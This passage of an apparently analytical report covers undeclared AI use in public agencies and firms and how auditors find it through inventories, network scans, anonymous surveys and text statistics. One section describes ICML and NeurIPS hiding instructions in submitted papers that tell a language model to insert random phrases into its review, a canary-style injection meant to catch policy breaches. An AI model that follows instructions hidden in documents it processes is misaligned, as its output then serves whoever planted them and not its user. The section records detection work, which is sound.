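Human decision-makers also serve purposes other than accuracy. A caseworker who predicts no better than the tool can still notice that a medical report belongs to someone else, or listen to a claimant whose circumstances the form did not cover. Someone who is refused a benefit today needs a person with the power to change the result, and public approval of the tool two years ago does not provide one. Green is right that an appeal puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, and many will never use it, but this is a reason to add his institutional checks to individual review rather than replace individual review with them.

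Some newer rules already address part of his criticism. The AI Act and the US memo require human oversight alongside other duties, so having a human reviewer does not release an agency from the rest. The loophole he describes is larger in British law and in the original wording of Article 22. In British law, meaningful human involvement exempts a decision from the safeguards for automated ones.

His alternative has its own problem, because an agency must write the justification before anyone knows how staff will use the tool. The welfare office could sincerely describe its program as advisory, win approval with evidence from a careful trial, and then lose half its caseworkers in a budget cut. The remaining caseworkers would stop reading the files, but the approved document would stay the same. Any approval would therefore have to expire, and to renew it the agency would need evidence of how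 its staff were using the tool.

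## How hidden dependence weakens oversight of AI

Overseers such as auditors, regulators and senior managers usually start from the institution's own records, including its inventory of systems, written restrictions, incident reports and the signatures on its decisions. If the work depends on technology the institution doesn't acknowledge, all of these records can mislead.

| What the overseer believes | What may be true | State of the evidence |
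|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists the AI in use | Staff and contractors use AI that nobody listed | Auditors have documented omissions; harm from them is mostly inferred |
| Risk assessments describe the real work | Staff ignore the restrictions that the assessments assume | Interviews document the gap; a serious accident is inferred |
| Few incident reports mean few incidents | Reporting an incident would mean admitting a breach | Surveys document hidden use; the number of unreported incidents is unknown |
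| The person who signed made the decision | The tool's output settled it | Documented in policing; inferred for unlisted tools |
| The institution can stop using a tool when told to | The work can't continue without it | Missed deadlines are documented; dependence is only sometimes the proven cause |

### Uses missing from the inventory

US federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventories list about 3,600 uses, nearly 70 per cent more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total excludes the Defense Department, so nobody could have learned from it that the military relied on Claude.

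NASA's inventory grew from 18 AI uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. Its spokeswoman said that neither the agency's strategy nor its use of AI had changed much. NASA had started to include research projects, partly because the reporting requirements had changed. If she is right, the 2024 inventory contained only about 4 per cent of what NASA listed a year later, and a reader comparing the two would have mistaken a change in reporting for a large increase in AI use.

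The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the list left out several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases. It also left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, partly from biometric data. Staff omitted these important uses mostly through confusion. The officials responsible said they knew about the agency's AI rules but not that the rules applied to contracted tools. The investigators added that listing their tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement.

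Other entries were late or unclear. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a tool to identify employees who might be a security threat, but did not list it in the inventory until June 2025. Another entry covered a model the IRS had built to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units now also used it to select returns for audits aimed at non-compliance, so GAO counted three uses where the IRS counted one. In all, 62 entries had at least one problem. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff.

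The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) could not establish whether the department's inventory of AI tools was complete. The department compiles the inventory by asking owners once a year to report their tools, according to the office's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The department has since agreed to add an AI checklist to every IT purchase. That should catch tools the department buys, but not a free chatbot or a script that an employee writes.

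Some agencies produced no list. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024.

British departments publish a record of each tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In 2024 there were seven records, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had listed 55 automated tools in use by public authorities (*Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent*). The government then made the records mandatory for central departments, and by April 2026 it had published 125 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). It also met a pledge to publish a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The pledge did not cover tools that departments had missed or adopted later, or the public bodies attached to departments. In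 February 2026 a minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in operation (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 133 of the British records with 135 British entries in a European catalogue and could match only six. They warn that the unmatched entries are not necessarily omissions, because the two lists may define tools differently or give the same tool different names. Even so, an overseer who relied on either list alone would have missed most of what the other contained.

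An inventory can also list tools that nobody uses. Two English police forces published a record in 2022 for a tool that estimates the risk of further domestic abuse, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that the record had not changed by 2025, although the project was on hold.

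None of these audits traced an injury to a missing entry, so the harm is inferred from how little scrutiny even the listed uses receive. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses deployed by US agencies lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Unlisted uses presumably receive even less scrutiny.

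### What a sample of declared uses misses

Suppose an agency has 100 uses of AI and declares 40 of them. An inspector samples 10 of the 40, finds 2 faulty, and estimates that 8 of the 40 are faulty. Because she believes the declared list is complete, she reports 8 faulty uses for the whole agency. But if 40 per cent of the 60 undeclared uses are faulty, they add another 24, for a total of 32.

Her sample is small, so even the estimate of 8 is uncertain. At 95 per cent confidence, 2 faults in a sample of 10 are consistent with 2 to 20 faulty uses among the 40. The true total of 32 is well outside that range because the margin of error covers only chance in sampling the declared uses, not the uses left undeclared. If she examined all 40 declared uses and found exactly 8 faulty, she would be more confident in a total that was still 24 too low.

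The size of the mistake depends on the failure rate among the undeclared uses:

| Share of undeclared uses that are faulty | Faulty uses in the whole agency |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| 20%, the same as declared uses | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| 40% | 8 + 24 = 32 |

Undeclared uses may fail more often because nobody has tested or authorised them. Many are trivial, such as asking a chatbot to shorten an email, and may do little harm when they fail, but the tools missing from the IRS inventory were not trivial. Nobody has measured the failure rate of undeclared uses across an institution, so the 40 per cent figure is only an illustration.

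### Safety arguments built on rules nobody follows

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough to operate. Like any risk assessment, it describes how people work. If that description is false, the argument can fail even if every test was conducted honestly.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between December 2025 and April 2026 with 32 leaders from 27 Australian critical infrastructure organisations, which provide communications, energy or water. Leaders at 26 of the organisations reported shadow AI, the use of AI tools without approval. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of people used unapproved tools.

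Australian law requires such operators to run a risk management programme and report cyber incidents. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that this kind of regulation assumes an operator can identify its systems, observe risky activity and later reconstruct what happened. Informal AI use undermines all three assumptions, a process they call "assurance erosion".

A hypothetical water company has to show that drawings of its treatment plants stay confidential. It argues that only authorised engineers can open the drawings, that the system logs every access, and that engineers work on them only in approved software. An auditor tests the access controls and the logs, and both work. The auditor's only evidence that engineers use approved software is a written policy. An authorised engineer then opens a drawing, which the system logs, and uploads it to a public chatbot for help with a report.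 The drawing has left the company even though none of the tested controls failed.

The Australian participants described something close to this. Staff had put engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions into tools such as ChatGPT. An organisation's description of its AI use could also become false without anyone breaking a rule, because suppliers switched on AI features in software it had already assessed. One participant gave the example of an AI analysis that revealed what a colleague earned, using only data the user had permission to see.

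The interviews are good evidence that formal descriptions of work were wrong, but weaker evidence of danger. The participants reported no major incidents and no unapproved AI agents, and most of the use they described was drafting and research. They were also senior, so they may have missed what front-line staff in their organisations do. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues add that the lack of visible harm made organisations more tolerant, which could let the risk grow.

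### Incidents nobody reports

Reporting an error made by a banned tool, unlike an approved one, requires an employee to admit that she broke the rules. Her manager would then have to explain why she was using it. If the company told its regulator, it might have to explain why the tool was missing from its risk programme.

A ban can look more successful than it is. Suppose staff make 60 errors a year with a chatbot and report 30 of them. The employer bans the chatbot, and use and errors both fall by half. But staff now report only 3 of the 30 errors that remain. Because reports have fallen by 90 per cent, the employer concludes that the ban has removed 90 per cent of the problem, when it has removed half.

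There is good evidence that people hide their use of AI. For example, 61 per cent of employees told Gillespie's team that they had avoided revealing it. Nobody knows how many errors they hide, and incident records can't be used to find out. The Australian interviews provide indirect evidence of concealment, since organisations mostly found inappropriate use through monitoring software. At one organisation, the software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

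Organisations also played down what they found. One participant called the incidents "real benign stuff". Another said a leak raised no compliance issue because it contained no customer data. By that standard, a leaked drawing of a treatment plant might not raise one either, although an attacker could find it more useful than a customer list.

Errors can go unrecorded because staff fear punishment, but also because their institution has no system for tracking them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs authorised two AI chat tools for use with patients' health information. Its inspector general found that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, according to FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. FedScoop reports that this limited the health service's ability to monitor errors. A doctor could have used these tools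 openly and still have had no reliable way to get an error investigated. Employers can at least make it less risky for staff to admit errors, and several of the Australian organisations responded to incidents with training instead of discipline.

### Blame for the person who signs

When an overseer investigates a bad decision, the file usually contains the signature of the person who made it. That person may be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to a machine absorbs the blame and protects the machine's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck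 open.

Besides being unfair, misplaced blame can end an investigation too early. Suppose 50 caseworkers each sign 20 decisions a week, and their tool makes the same serious mistake in one case in 200. Each caseworker will sign such a mistake about once every ten weeks, which looks like an ordinary lapse, but the office as a whole will sign five a week. If managers respond to each mistake by retraining the caseworker who signed it, the tool will keep making five a week.

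Green discusses an example from policing, a false arrest in Detroit. The police chief blamed the investigation, which was fair but left open whether the department should have been using the software at all.

An employee who used an unapproved tool is probably in a worse position than a caseworker with an official one, who can point to the recommendation on file. The employee may have no record of what a private chatbot told her, and mentioning its answer would mean admitting that she broke the rules. One Australian participant put the responsibility entirely on the user: "It does hallucinate ... it's all you". The study did not trace who was blamed for any particular error, so this part of the argument is inferred from incentives.

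### Orders to stop that come too late

An overseer who finds a dangerous tool may order an institution to stop using it. White House memo M-25-21, for example, gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI in place or stop using any tool that lacked them.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs supplied the required information for 90 deployed uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory were not high-impact after all, which exempted them. Several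 departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update.

A missed deadline does not prove that an agency depends on its tools. Homeland Security had been through two government shutdowns, and the Department of Energy may have been right about Copilot. Waiver applications would be better evidence, because an agency can get a waiver by showing that the safeguards would unacceptably impede critical operations, but FedScoop found hardly any applications. The clearest case of dependence is still the Defense Department, which needed months to move Maven off Claude.

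A standing rule at the Department of Agriculture forbids running any IT system without a security authorisation, but the inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without one. The rule had not prevented their use, and enforcing it would have meant switching off 89 per cent of the AI that the department had declared. The inspector general instead recommended better procedures, which may have been sensible, and the department promised to have them all in place by the end of 2026.

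Orders to stop using AI are even less effective when the tools are undeclared. In the inspector's example, an order sent to the owners of listed systems would reach 40 of the 100 uses, and the other 60 would continue. A general ban might reach them all, but nobody would have planned for the consequences. The benefits office that shrank to eight caseworkers while secretly using a chatbot would write a third fewer letters from the day its staff obeyed. The ministry would discover the dependence from the backlog, and then have to choose between enforcing its order and getting the letters written. This last harm is inferred, since no documented case shows what happens when an undeclared tool is subject to such an order.

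### What a widely broken rule can still achieve

Someone could accept all this and still defend the rules, because a rule that people often break may prevent the worst uses, keep someone legally responsible, and gradually bring practice closer to what it requires.

The number of violations is a poor guide to whether a rule prevents the worst uses. Suppose that without a ban, staff would put a chatbot to 100 uses, 10 of them dangerous, and that a ban stops 9 of the dangerous uses but only 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Staff still break the rule in 82 ways, only one of them dangerous. The Australian interviews fit this pattern, since participants reported casual use almost everywhere but none in safety-critical work. But one participant credited the locks on sensitive systems and the training of the few people in charge of them, which suggests that the written policy did little to prevent dangerous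 use.

This defence works only when the most harmful uses are also the hardest to carry out unnoticed. It fails, for example, when a detective arrests someone based on a facial recognition match, because the most harmful way to break the rule also saves the detective time.

Rules also preserve liability. US banks paid billions of dollars in penalties for texting that almost everyone in the industry did, because the record-keeping rule was still in force. The penalties fell on the banks, which had benefited from the practice and could change it. If only the caseworker who signed is liable, the institution keeps the benefit of the tool and has little reason to change.

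The British transparency records are the best evidence that compliance with a rule can improve over time. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that departments added 53 records in about a year after the standard became mandatory, bringing the total to 59. The total more than doubled in the following year. Some of that growth may reflect new tools, but the pledge to cover tools identified by March 2025 suggests that much of it came from late records for existing tools.

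Pi and colleagues note that nobody verifies these records and that departments face no formal penalty for failing to publish one. But Murray told Parliament that teams must commit to publishing a record before they receive money for a relevant tool. The public deadline and the hold on funding gave departments reasons to comply beyond the instruction itself. Neither applies to an employee using a free chatbot. People can also follow a rule less closely when enforcement weakens, as bankers may with the rules on text messages now that the SEC has lost interest in them.

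A rule that reduces harm can still leave an overseer less well informed. Several Australian organisations chose to monitor public AI tools instead of blocking them because they expected a ban to push staff onto personal devices, where, one participant said, "we can't see it at all". Monitoring prevents less but lets the organisation know what staff do, a tradeoff that makes sense for low-risk drafting but much less sense for plant drawings. An institution can still defend a ban if its risk assessments assume that some staff will break it.

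## How auditors find undeclared use

An inspector who doubts an inventory has to look for undeclared AI in records the organisation keeps for other reasons. In a hypothetical insurance company, no single record would reveal all five of these uses: a claims handler pastes letters into a chatbot's website, an analyst runs an agent he wrote himself, a manager pays for an AI transcription service with a company card, a salesman has let an AI assistant read his work mailbox, and a lawyer drafts contracts with a chatbot on her own phone.

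| Evidence | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | The claims handler's visits to the chatbot, and the analyst's connection to an AI service | Private phones, laptops away from the company network, and models that run on the laptop itself |
| Software on devices | Installed AI products | The analyst's script, which has no installer, and whether anyone uses an installed product |
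| Purchases and expense claims | The manager's subscription, with its cost and start date | Free tools, and AI features that an existing supplier adds at no extra charge |
| Account permissions | The salesman's assistant and what it may read | Text that people copy and paste by hand |
| Interviews | Possibly the lawyer's phone, and why she uses it | Whatever people hide, forget or do not recognise as AI |
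| The work itself | Stock chatbot phrases or invented sources in letters and contracts | Who used AI, which tool they used, and any output that a person rewrote |

Auditors can find chatbots more easily than agents in network logs. Canale and Soulis point out that a log shows a connection to an AI service but not which program opened it. An analyst's undeclared script therefore looks the same as an approved application that uses the same service. One commercial product recognises more than 31,000 applications in network traffic, but it cannot identify any that are missing from its catalogue.

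An auditor can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many users are missing from both. Suppose network logs identify 60 users of unapproved AI and account permissions identify 50, with 30 people on both lists. The logs identified 30 of the 50 people on the permissions list, or 60 per cent. If they identified the same share of all users, the company has about 100, of whom 20 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. Some users could never appear on either list, so the true total is probably higher.

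### A detector for home-made agents

A program that connects to the internet and runs commands may be an agent, but many ordinary programs do the same. A software package installer, for example, downloads files and runs commands to set them up. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but connect to different services. A detector that relies only on behaviour must flag both or neither.

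Their own detector, a free Windows program called Agent Detector, also checks which service a program is connected to. It reads the list of running programs, their open connections, and the laptop's temporary record of the internet addresses it has looked up, and compares these with a catalogue of AI services. If a program is connected to a known AI service and has also started a shell, which runs commands on the computer, the detector reports it as a probable agent. It also looks for installed AI tools, models running on the laptop, and settings that redirect requests to an AI service.

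To test Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents, scripts that contacted real AI services or imitations of them and ran harmless commands. They added three AI components that were not agents, such as a script that queried a model but had no tools. They also included nine harmless workloads, three of which ran the agents' own scripts but contacted services such as an index of software packages instead of AI services. They ran everything five times on one workstation and compared Agent Detector with a list of known product names and two rules based only on behaviour.

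| Method | Agents found in most runs, of 12 | AI components found, of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script-running programs with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. The product list found nothing because the synthetic agents were not products.

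Agent Detector got its perfect score on cases that Canale and Soulis had already used to correct it. Earlier versions had flagged a harmless workload and missed four agents. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. Even if the nine harmless workloads had been a random sample of office software, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test is better evidence of why the behavioural rules fail than of how often the detector would be right in a real company.

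Timing is a more serious limitation. In a separate experiment, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. They scanned the computer 40 times at random moments and found the agent 15 times. If such an agent worked all day, eight hourly scans would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding it at least once. But if a script ran for only five seconds a day, at a random time, hourly scans would have only about a 30 per cent chance of finding it at least once in a year of 250 working days.

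Some agents are also hard to identify while they are running. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector needs the laptop's record of recent look-ups to tell them apart. In the tests, that record expired within five minutes, but the agents stayed connected for longer. The detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary and one that ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the laptop.

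The detector may list a tool as active when nobody is using it. On the first author's workstation, it correctly reported the AI tools he had installed, along with leftovers from three he had removed. It also listed two background services as active, although these run whether or not anyone opens their applications.

### Surveys that protect the people who answer

Scans of company equipment don't cover a lawyer's personal phone. US regulators got banks to collect messages from a sample of staff phones, but an ordinary employer would struggle to demand that. It can instead question staff using methods that let them admit to breaking a rule without incriminating themselves.

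In a list experiment, the auditor randomly divides employees into two groups. One group receives four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The other receives the same four plus "I have used an AI tool that my employer has not approved". Each person reports only how many are true. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, the extra statement added 0.4 per person, which implies that 40 per cent have used an unapproved tool.

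According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), the method works only if people report their totals truthfully and the sensitive statement does not change their answers to the others. It also doesn't protect an employee for whom all five statements are true, because an honest total of five reveals that the sensitive one is true. Designers reduce this risk by including a harmless statement that is true of few people.

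Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to hide each answer. Every employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. If u is the share who have used an unapproved tool,

share answering "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × u

Auditors can ask employees about undeclared use and have each one flip a coin to decide whether to answer honestly or just say "yes". If 70 per cent say "yes", the coin accounts for 50 percentage points. The other 20 come from the half who answered honestly, so undeclared use is 40 per cent. A manager who sees one employee's "yes" cannot tell whether it came from the coin.

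Both methods need more people than a direct question does. The table gives the approximate margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, when everyone answers as instructed and true use is 40 per cent. The list experiment figures use an assumed standard deviation of 0.9 for individual counts.

| Method | 100 employees | 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±10 points | ±3 points |
| Randomised response | ±18 points | ±6 points |
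| List experiment | ±35 points | ±11 points |

A list experiment in an office of 100 people is almost useless, because when the result is 40 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 75 per cent.

Randomised response has a different weakness. Some people refuse to give a false "yes", even when the coin toss requires it. If a tenth of employees always say "no", the share of "yes" answers in the example falls from 70 to 63 per cent, and the estimate from 40 to 26 per cent. A variant called the crosswise model avoids this by pairing the sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in January or February". People say only whether their two answers are the same or different, so neither reply sounds like a confession. But *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) warns that people are considered more likely to answer this version at random.

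*A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) cites a validation study in which randomised response came closer to the truth than list experiments did. That accuracy and a smaller margin of error make randomised response the better choice for a medium-sized office, provided staff understand how the coin toss works.

### A list experiment on AI use

People may under-report AI use even when a survey protects them. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They asked some workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and gave the rest a list experiment, which conceals individual answers. The direct question produced an estimate of 11.3 per cent and the list experiment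 14.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chat records suggested much higher use. A separate group of 408 workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, donated their chat histories, and 68.4 per cent of them had used it on a study at least once. About 63 per cent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If the donors were typical of weekly users and nobody else used AI, about 43 per cent of all workers would have used AI on a study, three times the list estimate.

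Dishonesty may not explain all of that gap. The donors' records covered an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and a worker could easily forget getting help with one of them two years ago. Only 13.5 per cent of donors had used ChatGPT on at least 2 per cent of their submissions, which is close to the survey figures, so respondents may have described what they usually do. The higher figure could also be inflated, because a language model classified the chats and its labels differed from a human's on 12 of 100 submissions in a check. A single error could count a worker who never used AI as a user. But the figure could also be too low, because the histories left out other chatbots, which most donors also used.

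AI assistance appeared in only 1 per cent of the donors' submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of that assistance. An auditor who counted only users could therefore report widespread AI use in an organisation where very little of the work involves AI.

### Estimating how much text AI wrote

Auditors can also check existing staff documents for AI-generated text. Much of the research on this is about peer review, in which experts write reports on whether a journal or conference should accept a paper. Thousands of people write similar reports under the same instructions, often close to a deadline.

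In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated the share of AI-written text in peer reviews without deciding who had written any particular review. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT, had a language model write others from the same instructions, and compared how often each adjective appeared in the two collections. Some adjectives were much more common in one collection than in the other. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, a sentence was about 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as in earlier years.

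If P is the pattern of words in human sentences and Q the pattern in AI sentences, a set of new reviews should follow the mixture

(1 − α) × P + α × Q

where α is the share that AI wrote or substantially changed. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 11 per cent of AI sentences. If it appears in 3 per cent of the new sentences, α is 20 per cent, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. The real method uses many adjectives together and chooses the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. Liang and colleagues checked it on collections they had mixed in known proportions.

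"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews at four conferences, including 10.6 per cent of sentences at ICLR 2024. It found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for *Nature* family journals. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, which is consistent with people turning to AI when they are short of time.

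The method depends heavily on the human baseline. In the example, suppose the staff of one office have always used "meticulous" in 2 per cent of their sentences. An auditor who assumed the usual 1 per cent would conclude that AI had written a tenth of their text when it had written none. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this problem by comparing a common baseline with separate ones for each country and field. It includes publications from 2021, before ChatGPT, when the share of AI-written text should be close to zero. An auditor could run the same check on an office's old reports.

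Small offices may not have enough old reports to use this method. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports errors below 3.5 per cent in earlier tests of the method, but those tests had large reference collections. *The Review Lottery* (2026) dropped a plan to use the method because a small collection would make the human baseline too noisy.

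Other researchers classify whole reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) classed 26.7 per cent of reviews at ICLR 2025 as AI-aided, and its combined figures for two years imply about 15.5 per cent for 2024. According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), the detection company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21 per cent of ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-generated. These percentages do not form a single trend, because an "AI-aided" review may be only partly AI-written.

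Classifiers have improved. The one in *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) flagged all 5,000 reviews that a model had generated and at most 0.4 per cent of the pre-2023 reviews from any source. Reviews that a person wrote and a model polished are harder to classify. In the same study, two flagged reviews of a submission repeated each other's points more than two unflagged ones did. A conference that collects three reviews may therefore be getting fewer than three independent opinions.

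### ICML's hidden instructions

None of these estimates proves that a particular reviewer broke a rule. The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, wanted such proof. One of their two policies for reviewers banned language models completely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

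In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers describe how they checked reviews for language model use. In each paper under review, they hid an instruction that a language model would read but a person would not normally see. It told the model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. If a reviewer gave the paper to a model and pasted in its answer, both phrases would probably appear in the review. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review, and a person checked every match.

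The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people, about 1.5 per cent of the reviews written under the ban. Most models they tested followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. But the check could catch only careless users, because reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the answer, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

After the conference, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compared the check with two other measures.

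| Measure under the ban | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | About 1.5% of reviews | Missed anyone who rewrote the output |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using a language model | Volunteers answered, and the organisers excluded people they had caught |
| Pangram's text classifier | 48% of sampled reviews not rated as human-written | May count human reviews that AI only polished |

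The organisers caught roughly 5 per cent of the about 10,900 reviewers under the ban. If the survey was representative, they caught fewer than one in five of those who broke the rule. The check very rarely flags reviewers who followed the rule, so it is good evidence against the people it caught, but it is a poor guide to how many others broke the rule.

ICML also provides randomised evidence on bans, which surveys of firms lack. The organisers randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy to a ban on AI use or a permissive policy. Pangram rated 52 per cent of reviews under the ban as at least partly AI-written, compared with 65 per cent under the permissive policy, so the ban reduced apparent AI use by about a fifth. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said the limits were unclear, though the second excuse is weak under a total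 ban.

### What organisations do after discovery

ICML enforced its rule by deleting the flagged reviews and removing 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 flagged reviewers, who had been required to review because they had submitted papers of their own. ICML warns on its *Peer-review Ethics* page that breaking the policy can lead to rejection, whatever the merit of the papers.

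Enforcement was practical because the organisers caught so few people. If they had caught all of the 22.5 per cent and deleted all their reviews, they would have lost about 12,000 of 53,000. Organisers who had to replace that many in a few weeks might prefer not to know about undeclared use.

Companies that discover an unapproved system usually replace it or keep it. In the study of 27 shadow systems that Canale and Soulis cite, organisations replaced 11, left eight with the business units that had built them, moved four to the IT department, and dropped four without a replacement. The systems they dropped or replaced usually had technical faults and depended on a few people or an unreliable supplier. They kept systems that worked well and mattered to the business, and the IT department tended to take these over when its policies were strict.

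A recycling company dropped its truck-routing system after the technology became outdated and the developer went bankrupt. Managers did not think routing was important enough to replace the system immediately. An IT services company replaced a database that one employee had built, but kept his knowledge by involving him in designing the new one. A bank moved a market data system to its IT department because too many people relied on it for the bank to turn it off.

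These cases come from interviews in 2015 and 2016 with people who chose examples they found revealing, so they do not show how often each outcome occurs. They may also be a poor guide to AI agents, which staff can build and abandon much faster.

An organisation can also offer an amnesty, promising not to punish anyone who declares a tool by a certain date, but this promise alone may not persuade people to come forward. The worker in the earlier example, who gained $100 a week from a forbidden tool and faced an expected penalty of $40, would stay silent if she had to give the tool up. If the employer offered an approved tool that gave her $80 of the benefit, declaring would be worthwhile because she would lose only $20 and avoid the $40 penalty. An amnesty that takes away every declared tool would attract mainly people who were about to stop anyway.

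Staff also have to believe the promise. Research on performance reviews suggests that managers rate employees lower for using unapproved technology, even when the results are good. An employee who escapes formal discipline could still lose a promotion, so declaring her use to someone outside her line of management would be safer.

### Privacy and the risk of driving use out of sight

A detector that finds unapproved AI also monitors employees. Agent Detector does not read prompts or documents, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly reports naming a user and a tool add up to a record of when that person works. They argue that under the GDPR a private employer would usually rely on its legitimate interest in security rather than on consent, which employees can rarely refuse freely. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so they need another legal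 basis. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring in advance, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

Canale and Soulis chose to inform users instead of blocking their tools. When their detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows a notice with the employer's AI policy, which the user must acknowledge. Like several of the Australian organisations, they expect blocking to push people towards personal devices, and they argue that many would comply if they knew the rule. That is plausible for staff who have never heard of the rule, but someone who sees the same warning every hour may also move to a private laptop. Nobody has yet tested the notice on a real workforce.

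Secret checks can also damage trust. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, hid similar instructions in its papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed them when he converted a paper to another format. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers, but withdrew the rejection after finding the same instructions in a second paper. He argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's check, said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

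Both may be right, since honest reviewers can resent being tested and still want cheats caught. The practical objection is that publicity weakens the check. Some respondents to ICML's survey already considered the check obsolete because reviewers and newer models could avoid it. If NeurIPS catches fewer people than ICML did, its organisers will not know from that figure alone whether reviewers have stopped using AI or learned to hide it.

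An auditor can distinguish a real fall in use from better hiding by measuring use in a way that does not depend on detection software. Suppose a company's scans find 200 users of unapproved AI before it starts disciplining people and 100 a year later. If randomised response surveys put use at 40 per cent both times, staff have probably moved to other devices. If the survey estimate has also halved, the policy is more likely to have worked, although fear of discipline could also have made people answer less honestly.

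Anonymous methods are also enough when the auditor only needs to know whether an inventory is badly incomplete. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes using randomised response with watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI-written text, so that an analyst could estimate the AI-written share of a large collection without exposing individual writers. A water company trying to find out who uploaded its plant drawings would need to identify the device and the user, which such methods would not do. It therefore has a stronger case for individually monitoring the people who can open the drawings than for monitoring everyone who writes letters.

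## How auditors measure how far decisions depend on a tool

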